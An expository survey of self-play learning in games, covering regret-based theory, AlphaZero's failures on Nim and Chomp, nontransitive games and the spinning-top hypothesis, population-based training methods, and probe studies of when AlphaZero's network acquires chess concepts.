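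The gap seems to matter, judging by the numbers in the table. Going from phase 1 to phase 2b raises the coefficient by 98 and lowers the regret by 0.14, which gives a δλ / δG of about 700. Going directly from phase 1 to phase 3 gives about 590. The idealised learner should therefore reach phase 3 first and never settle in phase 2b, but 23 of the 25 runs did settle there. The estimates are noisy, and a phase 2b coefficient below about 110, rather than the estimated 126, would remove the discrepancy. Or gradient descent may stop at phase 2b because that phase is easier to reach from phase 1. The experiment supports the predicted direction, from simple to complex, better than it supports the formula for when each switch happens.

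The theorem also assumes a fixed task, but in self-play a policy's regret can change when the opponent changes, even if the policy stays the same. Language models trained by reinforcement learning, unlike the gridworld networks, start with skills from pretraining on text, so the order in which skills appear may depend on which ones the model had nearly learned beforehand.

### Rules that never arrive

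According to the formula, the policy with the lowest regret is always favored in the end. In practice, *n*\* may far exceed any realistic amount of training, or gradient descent may be unable to reach that policy. The clearest examples come from impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available.

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play follows a simple rule. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of 1s, and is winning otherwise. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the ones column contains five 1s and the eights column contains one. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes every column even, and it is the only winning move.

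People can learn this rule in minutes, but an approximate version of it is of little use. Changing a single binary digit can turn a lost position into a won one, and a player who can see every heap except one usually can't tell who is winning. In chess, by contrast, just counting the pieces is a good guide to who is ahead. A chess network can improve by small steps, while a Nim network has few useful steps between knowing nothing and knowing the rule. (Go has a milder example in ladders, long forced chases that beginners learn early and self-play programs learn late.)

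Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. After about 500 rounds of training, the value network correctly classified positions as won or lost in about 90 per cent of cases with five heaps, just over 60 per cent with six and about 50 per cent with seven. The five-heap figure is weak evidence of learning, because only 384 of the 3,840 possible positions, all of which were tested, are lost for the player to move, and a network that classified every position as won would also score 90 per cent. The policy network gives better evidence, since it picked winning moves far more often than random play with five heaps, though hardly more often with seven.

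Although the seven-heap agent had not learned the rule, its play still improved. Its Elo rating, measured against its earlier versions, rose for about 420 rounds before levelling off.

Zhou and Riis describe this gap by distinguishing a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. A champion only has to start by taking the heap of 2. After that, every move removes one heap, and the champion is bound to take the last one. An expert has to be able to determine whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even in any position.

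Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) found a similar gap in Chomp, another impartial game, in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. On a square grid, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left one. This leaves only the top row and the left column, which are equally long, and the first player then answers each move in one with the same move in the other. In the games printed in the paper for 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, AlphaZero followed this strategy without a mistake.

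Boards with unequal sides have no such symmetry. For each of these boards, and for Connect Four, Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero with three random seeds and checked 60 complete games against a perfect solver. Every game contained at least one mistake. The table shows how often AlphaZero and a second version chose one of the solver's best moves. The second version used the same network and number of games but was given the solver's best moves during training.

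| Game | AlphaZero: best moves | AlphaZero: perfect games | With solver's moves: best moves | With solver's moves: perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |

On both Chomp boards, ordinary AlphaZero made its first mistake on the opening move in every game. The network was able to represent much better play, so its size does not explain this failure. Even the version that learned from the solver did not master the whole game. It played perfectly from the starting position on the 10 × 11 board but found a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play.

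Training was short, at 7,000 self-play games per Chomp run and 14,000 for Connect Four, and the researchers tested only the final checkpoints. Longer training might have produced better play. But even with more games, a self-play agent may not learn to avoid mistakes that its opponent fails to punish. In Connect Four, AlphaZero went on to win from 14.4 per cent of the positions that the solver classified as lost for the player to move. If this happens during training, the value network learns to rate losing positions as good, and the agent is less likely to replace the simple policy that led to them.

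## Why self-play can go in circles: the mathematics of nontransitive games

Because the opponent keeps changing in self-play, an agent can beat its latest opponent at every step of training without making any overall progress.

Self-play can go in circles in rock-paper-scissors. If the agent plays rock, the next version learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before, but the fourth plays just like the first. A game is called nontransitive if it has strategies A, B and C such that A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The onset of a skill is less informative in such a game, because the agent can drop the skill and relearn it in later cycles.

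### Splitting a game into ratings and cycles

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a game by a function φ(v, w), the payoff to agent *v* when it plays agent *w*. One side's gain is the other's loss, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). In what follows, the payoff is the share of games won minus the share lost. If there are no draws, a payoff of 0.7 means winning 85 per cent of the games.

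A game is transitive if every agent has a rating *f* and the payoff is the difference between the ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Self-play works well here. An agent that beats its predecessor must have a higher rating, so it also beats everything its predecessor could beat.

A game is cyclic if every agent's payoffs average zero over all opponents, so that its wins against some are offset by losses to others. Two examples are rock-paper-scissors and the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc and v's payoff against w is φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The best reply to any opponent in the disc game is the point on the rim a quarter-turn clockwise from it, so an agent that starts on the rim and repeatedly moves to the best reply to itself returns to its starting point after four steps.

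Few games are purely one or the other, but Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The rating *f*(*v*) is the agent's average payoff against all agents, and the cyclic part *c* is whatever the ratings leave over:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

Suppose a game has three strategies. Strategy 1 beats strategy 2 by 0.7, strategy 2 beats strategy 3 by 0.7, and strategy 3 beats strategy 1 by 0.1. Each strategy gets 0 against itself, so strategy 1's average payoff is (0 + 0.7 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.2. The averages for strategies 2 and 3 are 0 and −0.2.

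| Pairing | Payoff | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 against 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 against 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

Going by the ratings, strategy 3 should lose to strategy 1 by 0.4, but it wins by 0.1. The cyclic part is rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 0.5 for each win.

*Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (2022) gives a direct formula for the cyclic part. For strategies *i* and *j*, it adds up the payoffs around the loop from *i* to *j* to *k* and back to *i*, then averages these sums over every strategy *k*. If ratings fully explained the payoffs, each sum would be zero. In the example, the loop through all three strategies adds up to 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.5. The sum is zero when *k* is *i* or *j*, so the average over the three choices of *k* is 0.5.

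Now suppose an agent starts with strategy 1 and always learns the best response to its latest version, meaning the strategy with the highest payoff against it. It moves to strategy 3, then to 2, then back to 1, and repeats this cycle forever. Its first step takes it from the highest-rated strategy to the lowest-rated one. The starting point also determines the order in which the agent discovers the strategies. It discovers them in the order 2, 1, 3 if it starts with strategy 2, and in the order 3, 2, 1 if it starts with strategy 3.

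Each strategy in this game loses to another, but a mixture of them can be safe. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Here, both players choose strategies 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 7/15, 1/15 and 7/15. Each strategy has an average payoff of 0 against this mixture. The lowest-rated strategy gets as much weight as the highest-rated one, so the weights cannot be inferred from the ratings alone.

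### Where the split can mislead

A game can have a large cyclic part without containing a cycle. Suppose that strategy 1 beats both of the others by 0.1, and strategy 2 beats strategy 3 by 0.9. Strategy 1 beats everyone, so there is no cycle. But the ratings are about 0.07, 0.27 and −0.33, which puts strategy 2 on top, and each pairing has a cyclic part of 0.3. Ratings can match the margins exactly only if the margins add up, and a clear order doesn't require that, since each strategy only has to beat those below it. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) uses games of this type to show that Elo ratings can rank players wrongly even when the players have a clear order.

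The ratings also depend on which other strategies are in the table. If we add a second copy of strategy 3 to the original example, the ratings become 0.125 for strategy 1, 0.175 for strategy 2 and −0.15 for each copy of strategy 3. Strategy 2 now has the highest rating, although the game has not changed. A table of checkpoints can easily have this problem, because an agent that changes slowly for a while leaves many near-copies of itself. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging, which weights opponents by their share in the equilibrium, so that adding copies does not change the ratings. By that measure, all three strategies in the example are equally good.

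A table that leaves out strategies can hide a cycle. If it includes only rock and paper, for example, paper looks like the better strategy. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that whenever an agent seems to be beaten outright, it may belong to a cycle that the table shows only in part.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that cycles are most common at middling levels of skill. A few strategies at the bottom lose to nearly everything. Many styles of play in the middle beat one another in circles, and the number of styles shrinks again towards the top. A drawing of the game with skill as the height and the number of cycles as the width looks like a spinning top. If cycles were equally common at every level of skill, self-play would probably get stuck early.

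In the strict version of this idea, the strategies fall into layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below it, so cycles occur only within a layer. From bottom to top, layer size never decreases up to the largest layer and never increases after it.

Real games do not divide so neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser method called Nash clustering. They find the equilibrium of the whole game and put every strategy it uses into the first cluster. They then remove those strategies, find the equilibrium of the remaining game, and repeat until no strategies are left. A cluster's place in the sequence measures skill, and its size measures how nontransitive the game is at that level. The cyclic example above forms a single cluster of three. The example in which strategy 1 beats everyone forms three clusters of one, in the right order, so the method avoids the error found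 in ratings.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that long cycles exist in games such as Go. Each player can use its early moves as a code to announce which strategy it is following. Both players then look up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose, perhaps by resigning. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. Each player in Go can transmit at least 1,000 bits this way, which allows a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But no one would play these strategies in earnest, and the proof does not establish that the game has the shape of a top.

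To look for the shape, the researchers tested nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, 3 × 3 Hex, Go and Quoridor each on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, and StarCraft II. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, so they had to sample. For each board game they set up 2,000 programs using two standard search methods at various strengths, with 50 seeds for each setting. Of these, 900 searched for ways to lose. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 programs per game, and each pair played twice, with each program going first once.

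In all nine games, the largest clusters were in the middle. Some games invented for game theory had different shapes. In Blotto, for example, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing towards the top because the best strategy randomizes among more and more arrangements.

### How much of the shape comes from the sample

A cluster cannot contain more strategies than the researchers sampled at its level, so a sample with most of its strategies at the middle levels will tend to produce a spinning-top shape. The point at the bottom also depends on including programs that try to lose, which nobody would normally train.

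Czarnecki and colleagues provide some support for this objection in an appendix. They give each strategy a random strength from a bell curve, add random noise to each pairing, and get the same spinning-top shape. They offer this as a possible model of real games, but because random numbers can produce the shape, finding it is weak evidence of anything special about a game.

The StarCraft II sample has a different problem because its 900 agents came from the league that trained DeepMind's AlphaStar, in which new agents learned to beat earlier ones. The earliest agents therefore lose to almost everyone, as they would if they had been trying to lose. The researchers acknowledge that the result may reflect AlphaStar's training rather than StarCraft II itself.

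Human games avoid some of these problems, since no researcher picks the strategies. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023), which studied Xiangqi (Chinese chess) played online, both found the spinning-top shape in games between people. Chess players also tended to improve more slowly at ratings where nontransitivity was high. However, middling players may be the most numerous in these records, which could contribute to the shape here too.

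Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million online chess games between strong players. When they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, their method found no cycle in the main pattern of results. This fits the hypothesis, because strong players should be near the narrow top. StarCraft II tournament results looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

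### What the hypothesis implies about order

In a game with strict layers, every strategy beats all strategies in lower layers, so a self-play agent cannot fall to a lower layer if each new version beats the previous one. It can only circle within its layer or move up. All runs should therefore pass through the layers in the same order, although some may skip layers.

The styles within a level have no such order. Chance and the point where an agent enters the level determine which styles it tries and in what sequence. Some styles may appear in every run and others in only one, and an agent may drop a style and return to it later. Agents trained to play capture the flag did discard some behaviours, though not necessarily because of a cycle. Runs should differ most in the middle of training, where there are the most styles, and become more alike near the top.

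The prediction is weaker for Nash clusters. A higher cluster does at least as well as a lower one when each plays the best mixture of its members, but a single member of the higher cluster can still lose to a member of the lower one, so an agent can fall back to a lower cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues did not compare the order of skills between training runs, so their results do not test the prediction directly.

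They do suggest that an agent's starting point affects how many cycles it encounters. Using search, or first training the network to imitate human players, rules out many weak strategies, so the agent starts at a higher skill level, where there are fewer cycles. This may help explain why AlphaZero, which uses search in every game, succeeded with plain self-play.

### Training against more than the latest opponent

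The oldest remedy is fictitious play. The agent learns the best response to an even mixture of all its past strategies, adds that response to the list, and repeats. In the three-strategy example, it still visits the strategies in the order 1, 3, 2, 1, but stays with each for longer. After 63 rounds, it has played strategy 1 in 27 rounds, strategy 2 in 7 and strategy 3 in 29. These shares of 43, 11 and 46 per cent are fairly close to the equilibrium. The average of its strategies settles down, but the strategy at the latest checkpoint keeps cycling.

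A drawback is that the agent spends much of its time on old opponents that it beats easily. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a variant, prioritised fictitious self-play, in which agent A meets a past opponent B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all past opponents C, and *f* is a function that the researchers choose. If *f*(*x*) is 1 − *x*, an opponent that A beats 40 per cent of the time comes up six times as often as one that A beats 90 per cent of the time.

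Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combine several such methods in one algorithm, called policy-space response oracles. It works as follows:

1. Start with a single policy that acts at random.
2. Have all the policies collected so far play one another, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often each policy should appear as an opponent.
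4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against that mixture of opponents, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

The rule in step 3 determines the method. Choosing only the newest policy leads to the endless cycle described above. Choosing all policies equally often gives fictitious play, and choosing them with the probabilities from the table's Nash equilibrium gives an older method called double oracle.

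Suppose double oracle starts with strategy 1 in the three-strategy example. The best response is strategy 3, which beats strategy 1, so the equilibrium between the two is to always play strategy 3. The best response to that is strategy 2. These steps are the same as in self-play, but the table now contains all three strategies, and no strategy beats their 47–7–47 mixture, so the algorithm stops. Lanctot and colleagues point out that the algorithm has to collect every strategy in the game in the worst case, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. This would be hopeless for a game the size of chess, though a narrow top would mean that far fewer strategies are needed.

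Czarnecki and colleagues tested how many opponents self-play needs to avoid going in circles, using their tables of sampled strategies instead of training new agents. They started with a population of the weakest strategies and kept replacing the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles in all nine games. Above a certain size, which varied from game to game, the population reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. No population was large enough in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in a game with pure Elo ratings.

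Self-play may find the right strategies and then lose them. Balduzzi and colleagues compared it with fictitious play and double oracle on Blotto, a game in which each player divides 10 coins among three areas. Self-play did worst when they judged it by its final agent, but slightly better than both other methods when they included every agent it had produced. In a related game, differentiable Lotto, self-play did worst even with all its agents included.

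Training against a mixture can also make agents from separate runs more compatible. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in separate runs with different seeds, then had agents from different runs play each other. The pair's combined reward fell by 34 per cent on one map, from 30.4 to 20.0, and by 72 per cent on another. The agents had apparently adapted to the habits of the opponent they trained with. With a parallel version of the algorithm above, the losses were 5.5 and 15 per cent. In a game of collecting apples, where players hardly need to react to each other, agents from different runs did almost as well together as agents from the same run.

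### Measuring cycles in trained agents

Researchers often look for cycles by having saved checkpoints play one another. *ShuttleArena* (2026) did this for agents that learned simulated badminton by self-play, with 200 rallies per pair. In the run shown in the paper, later checkpoints usually, but not always, beat earlier ones. Partway through this run, training switched from the newest opponents to a wider range of past ones, and checkpoints after the switch won most of their rallies against many of the earlier checkpoints. Agents with more varied opponents generally kept improving for longer, though results varied across seeds.

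With 200 rallies, a measured win rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so some of the exceptions may be noise. Even the cycle in the three-strategy example would be hard to confirm, because strategy 3 wins only 55 per cent of its games against strategy 1 and could lose most of a sample of 200.

A simple way to measure cycling is to count the triplets in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) did this for Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. A language model rewrote the programs each round to beat earlier ones; they were not trained by reinforcement learning. When each new program had to face the last 10 champions instead of only the latest one, the number of cycles across all runs fell by 77 per cent.

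*GARIP* (2026) tests a method that pulls an agent towards a running average of its past policies, which should stop it from going in circles. The paper measures how easy each agent is to exploit by freezing it and training a new opponent to beat it. With eight seeds per game, the method helped in games where plain self-play cycled. Plain self-play did not cycle in a small game of dropping pieces on a 3 × 4 board. There it was the hardest to exploit, and the new opponent won only 25 per cent of the time. Remedies for cycling can therefore make an agent easier to exploit when there is no cycling to prevent.

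The choice of remedy may also matter less than where training starts. *VGC-Bench* (2025) compared self-play, fictitious play and double oracle in competitive Pokémon, where each player brings a team and the best team depends on the opponent's. None of the three was clearly the best, although fictitious play was the most reliable. Agents that had first learned to imitate human players generally beat those that had not. The spinning-top hypothesis would predict this if imitation lets an agent skip the widest part of the top.

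## What AlphaZero's network knows about chess, and when

AlphaZero learned chess by plain self-play without getting stuck in a cycle, so its checkpoints range from random moves to superhuman play. McGrath and colleagues used them to find when different kinds of chess knowledge appeared. They examined the network's internals, its evaluations of positions, and the games it played. All three analyses found that knowledge of material appeared early, but they agree less on when other knowledge appeared.

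### Concepts and probes

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as one that returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose handwritten evaluation function has separate scores for material, mobility, king safety and so on. They programmed another 116 themselves, many of them for specific features such as forks, pins and isolated pawns.

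The researchers took the positions from 100,000 human games, picked at random from the archive of ChessBase, a chess software company. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. AlphaZero's own games change as it improves, so using the same human games throughout meant that any change in a probe's score had to come from the network. But Lovering and colleagues point out that positions from human games differ from those AlphaZero meets in self-play. The difference is presumably greatest early in training, when AlphaZero's games are near-random.

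AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 successive blocks, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, its activations. A probe multiplies every activation in one block by a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here *z* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant. If *c* is the true value of the concept, training the probe means choosing *w* and *b* to minimise

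average of (c − g(z))² + λ‖w‖₁

The second term is a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. It pushes most of them to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function maps the output to a value between 0 and 1. The network's own parameters don't change. McGrath and colleagues kept the probes simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept itself from the positions of the pieces.

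The penalty can also make a probe miss information. Suppose the network has a high activation on a queen's square whenever the opponent can capture that queen. A probe limited to a few weights will use the squares where queens are most often captured and miss threatened queens elsewhere. Its score will be imperfect even though the network's activations identify every case.

For concepts with many possible values, the score is the coefficient of determination,

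r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where both sums run over the test positions and c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose three test positions have material scores of −2, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2, compared with 8 for always predicting the average, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

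McGrath and colleagues compared these scores with three controls. They trained probes on the network's input to see which concepts were easy to read before any processing. They also trained probes on an untrained network, because even random processing turns the input into thousands of new combinations, some of which might happen to track a concept. Finally, they trained probes to predict random numbers, and those scored zero everywhere. The controls matter because the input already contains all the information about the position, and the network can only make some of it easier for a simple probe to read.

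### Reading a what-when-where plot

The researchers repeated this for every concept, at every block and at many checkpoints, and drew one plot per concept, which they call a what-when-where plot. One axis is the training step, the other is the block, and the height of the surface is the probe's score. The plot therefore shows when in training the concept became readable and where in the network this happens.

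Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, is a typical case. The probe's r² was very low at first, began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, r² exceeded 0.75 when the probe read the network after ten blocks. For many other concepts, r² began to rise at around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, r² typically climbs over the first ten blocks and then stays level, which suggests that the network has finished computing these concepts about halfway through its blocks.

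Some concepts never became readable to the probes, and a disproportionate number of these were about pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the probes' weights is the cause, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe needs more weights to track them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of another chess network, also notes that many of Stockfish's scores equal zero whenever the relevant pieces are missing. The probe then has few informative positions to learn from.

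In the trained network, the linear probe's scores for threats and imbalance peak in an early block and then drop sharply. (Imbalance compares the two sides' mixtures of pieces, including bonuses for combinations such as a pair of bishops.) Stockfish's material score also becomes harder to read from the later blocks after about 100,000 training steps. The network may use these quantities in a calculation and then discard them, since its last block only has to supply what the network needs to choose a move and predict the result. Or the later blocks may still contain them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

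*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) gives some reason to doubt the second explanation. It also found that human concepts fade in the deeper layers of a chess network, and they faded with all three kinds of probe it tried, including a small neural network that can detect nonlinear patterns. However, the study used a different network from AlphaZero's, and a larger probe might still have found the concepts.

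The point in training at which a concept seems to appear depends on which block of the network is probed. A researcher who probed only the last block might conclude that AlphaZero never learned about threats, or that it learned about them and then forgot.

A poor score can also mean that AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate a position differently. McGrath and colleagues looked at the test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore this because Stockfish's search looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening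 checkmate in one move, which is another sign that the network looks ahead.

All these probes look for concepts that people had already named. McGrath and colleagues also broke the trained network's activations down into 720 recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance. Some had a clear meaning, such as the number of enemy pieces that can move to each square, but most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack. It checked that another program could learn each concept and that the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, then used puzzles to teach the concepts to four leading grandmasters. So the network probably has knowledge that the what-when-where plots leave out, and it could have acquired that knowledge in a quite different order.

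### The order in which concepts affect the evaluation

Because so many concepts become readable at about the same time, the probes say little about their order. They also don't show whether the network uses a concept. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict the network's own evaluation of a position, *v*, from six of Stockfish's scores:

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

Here *c* contains the six scores, which they rescaled to vary by similar amounts, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. They fitted new weights at each checkpoint. A large weight means the network's evaluation tends to rise and fall with that concept's score when the other five stay the same.

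McGrath and colleagues describe the results differently in their 2021 preprint and in the version published in *PNAS* in 2022. The later version combines three training runs and reports when each weight first differed from zero by more than chance would explain.

| Concept | What Stockfish 8 measures | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Value of the pieces on the board | In use from 16,000 steps | Differs from zero at 2,000 |
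| Space | Safe central squares for knights and bishops | Late, with a low weight | Differs from zero at 2,000 |
| King safety | Attacks near the king, and the pawns sheltering it | From 32,000 | After 8,000, with a large increase from 32,000 |
| Mobility | Squares that the pieces attack | From 32,000 | After 8,000, with a large increase from 32,000 |
| Threats | Undefended pieces and similar dangers | From 32,000 | After 8,000, with a large increase from 32,000 |
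| Imbalance | Each side's mixture of pieces | Small negative weight | Small weight at 32,000, then back to about zero |

Material comes before king safety, mobility and threats in both versions of the paper. Space moves from late in training to joint first in the journal version, which uses a lower threshold for when a concept appears. The two descriptions are compatible, because a weight can be reliably different from zero at 2,000 steps and still be small much later. The lower threshold also moves the onset of king safety, mobility and threats from 32,000 steps to somewhere after 8,000.

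The network also took a long time to learn the value of material. In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's evaluation from the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The resulting piece values came close to the conventional ones, such as about nine pawns for a queen, only after 128,000 steps. The weight on king safety had been rising long before then, so the network was still adjusting its piece values while it learned about the king. According to an article on the ChessBase website, material became less important later in training as king safety and other concepts gained weight.

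At least two reasons could explain why the network learns material first. Material is simple to compute from the input, so a theory in which agents learn simple policies before complex ones would predict that it appears early. It may also be useful sooner, because an extra queen helps even against an opponent who moves almost at random, while a safe king matters little until opponents can organise an attack. The chess results fit both explanations.

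A concept's simplicity doesn't fully explain when the network learns it, though. A few lines of code can check whether a player has both bishops, but according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the plots of McGrath and colleagues show this concept most clearly very late in training. The concept may have been of little use to the network earlier.

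These weights are still only correlations. The network might rely on something that usually accompanies king safety rather than on king safety itself. In chess, it is often impossible to test this by changing one concept in a position and seeing whether the evaluation changes, because the change alters another concept too. For example, if a queen blocks an enemy rook's attack on its king, moving the queen off the line to save it from capture would leave the king in check. McGrath and colleagues suggest changing the activations directly instead, but warn that this could put the network in a state that never occurs in play and make its output meaningless.

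The step numbers also depend on the training settings, and McGrath and colleagues studied only the settings that gave the strongest player. For example, the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, fell to a tenth of its initial value at step 100,000. This may be part of the reason that the probe scores for Stockfish's total and the piece values both settle down by about step 128,000. The reported times are also coarse, since they are all powers of two in thousands of steps (2, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128). An onset at 32,000 may therefore mean only that the change happened some time after 16,000.

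### The second training run

McGrath and colleagues repeated the whole analysis on a run with a different seed to check that the probe results did not depend on a single run. They report "remarkable consistency" in how concepts developed in the two runs. Their evidence is an appendix with a second full set of what-when-where plots, which they say match the first. They give no measure of how closely the plots match, so the claim depends on comparing them by eye.

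Comparing the two runs by eye can easily confirm that most scores start low and rise sharply at around 32,000 steps. It is less reliable for judging the order in which concepts emerge, especially when so many rise together. The researchers could have recorded the onset of each of the 209 concepts in both runs, then calculated how well the two rankings agree and how often two concepts swapped places.

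The value weights in the journal version are better evidence, because they come from three seeds and have error bars. If material had come first in one run and last in another, the error bars on its average weight early in training would have been much wider. But the error bars describe the average over the runs, so mobility could still have come before threats in one run and after them in another. The runs also settled on different replies in some openings, so similar concepts didn't always lead to the same moves.

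Other researchers can't repeat the analysis on the original network, because DeepMind has not released it. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) reports replicating the concept results on open-source chess networks trained in a similar way. This suggests that the findings aren't specific to DeepMind's training runs.

### Kramnik's reading of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the paper's authors, compared the checkpoints by studying their games. He received 100 games from each of three pairings and wrote down his impressions before seeing any other results.

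The version from step 16,000 lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. Kramnik thought that it valued pieces crudely, went into bad exchanges and lost on material. The version from step 32,000 evaluated material well, but against the version from step 64,000 it won 1 game, drew 20 and lost 79. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety: the earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. He also found the later version somewhat better at everything.

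In the third pairing, the version from step 128,000 was better at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted pieces that the version from step 64,000 had sacrificed for an attack, defended successfully and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference in quiet positions and endgames. (The paper gives the result as 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which adds up to only 80 games, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.)

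This agrees well with the value weights, which Kramnik had not seen. But he was the only judge, and the games came from a single training run. The pairings also affected what he could see. When one side keeps losing pieces, the game is often over before king safety matters, so the version from step 32,000 could already have learned a good deal about king safety without showing it against such a weak opponent. Playing all the versions against the same strong opponent would have given a fairer comparison.

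### Do tactics come before positional play?

Kramnik also said that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactical skills before positional ones. Tactics are short sequences of forcing moves that win material or give checkmate, while positional play aims at advantages that may take many moves to matter.

McGrath and colleagues attribute this to search depth. Early in training, the policy prior is nearly uniform, so the search spreads its simulations across many moves. With 30 equally plausible moves in each position, 800 simulations are not quite enough to cover every two-ply sequence (30² = 900). If the prior has narrowed the choice to three moves per position, the same number can cover every six-ply sequence (3⁶ = 729). A tactical win may take only two or three plies, but the benefit of a positional move usually appears much later. On this account, AlphaZero can't acquire positional skill until its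 network has learned which moves to ignore.

To test the remark, Kramnik chose ten openings that lead to sharp tactical play, such as the Najdorf Sicilian and the King's Indian defence, and ten that lead to quieter positional play, such as the Berlin defence and the Queen's Gambit Declined. According to opening theory, all twenty are balanced. Two versions of AlphaZero played 100 games from each opening at about a second per move, so each row of the table covers 1,000 games. The percentages are the later version's results.

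| Versions | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The Elo gain comes from the later version's average score *p*, with a draw counting as half a win:

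Elo gain = 400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

In the first row, *p* is 0.823 + 0.068 = 0.891, which gives 365 points.

AlphaZero gained more in the tactical openings both times, by 22 and 29 points. Even if all the games were independent, the 95 per cent margins of error on these differences would be about 36 and 23 points, so the first difference could easily be chance and the second only just exceeds its margin. With only ten openings of each kind, a different selection could also have changed the result.

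Draws make the comparison harder to interpret. Positional openings produce more of them, and a draw pulls the score towards 50 per cent whatever the players' skill. If we leave out the draws, the ranking reverses. The version from step 128,000 won 91 per cent of the decisive games in positional openings and 81 per cent in tactical ones, while the version from step 64,000 won 98 and 95 per cent.

The test also measures how fast AlphaZero improved rather than what it learned first. If tactical skill came earlier, we would expect positional skill to catch up later, but the tactical openings still had the larger gain between 64,000 and 128,000 steps. The researchers didn't test any version from before step 32,000, when much of the tactical learning may have happened. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial evidence and say there may be other explanations.

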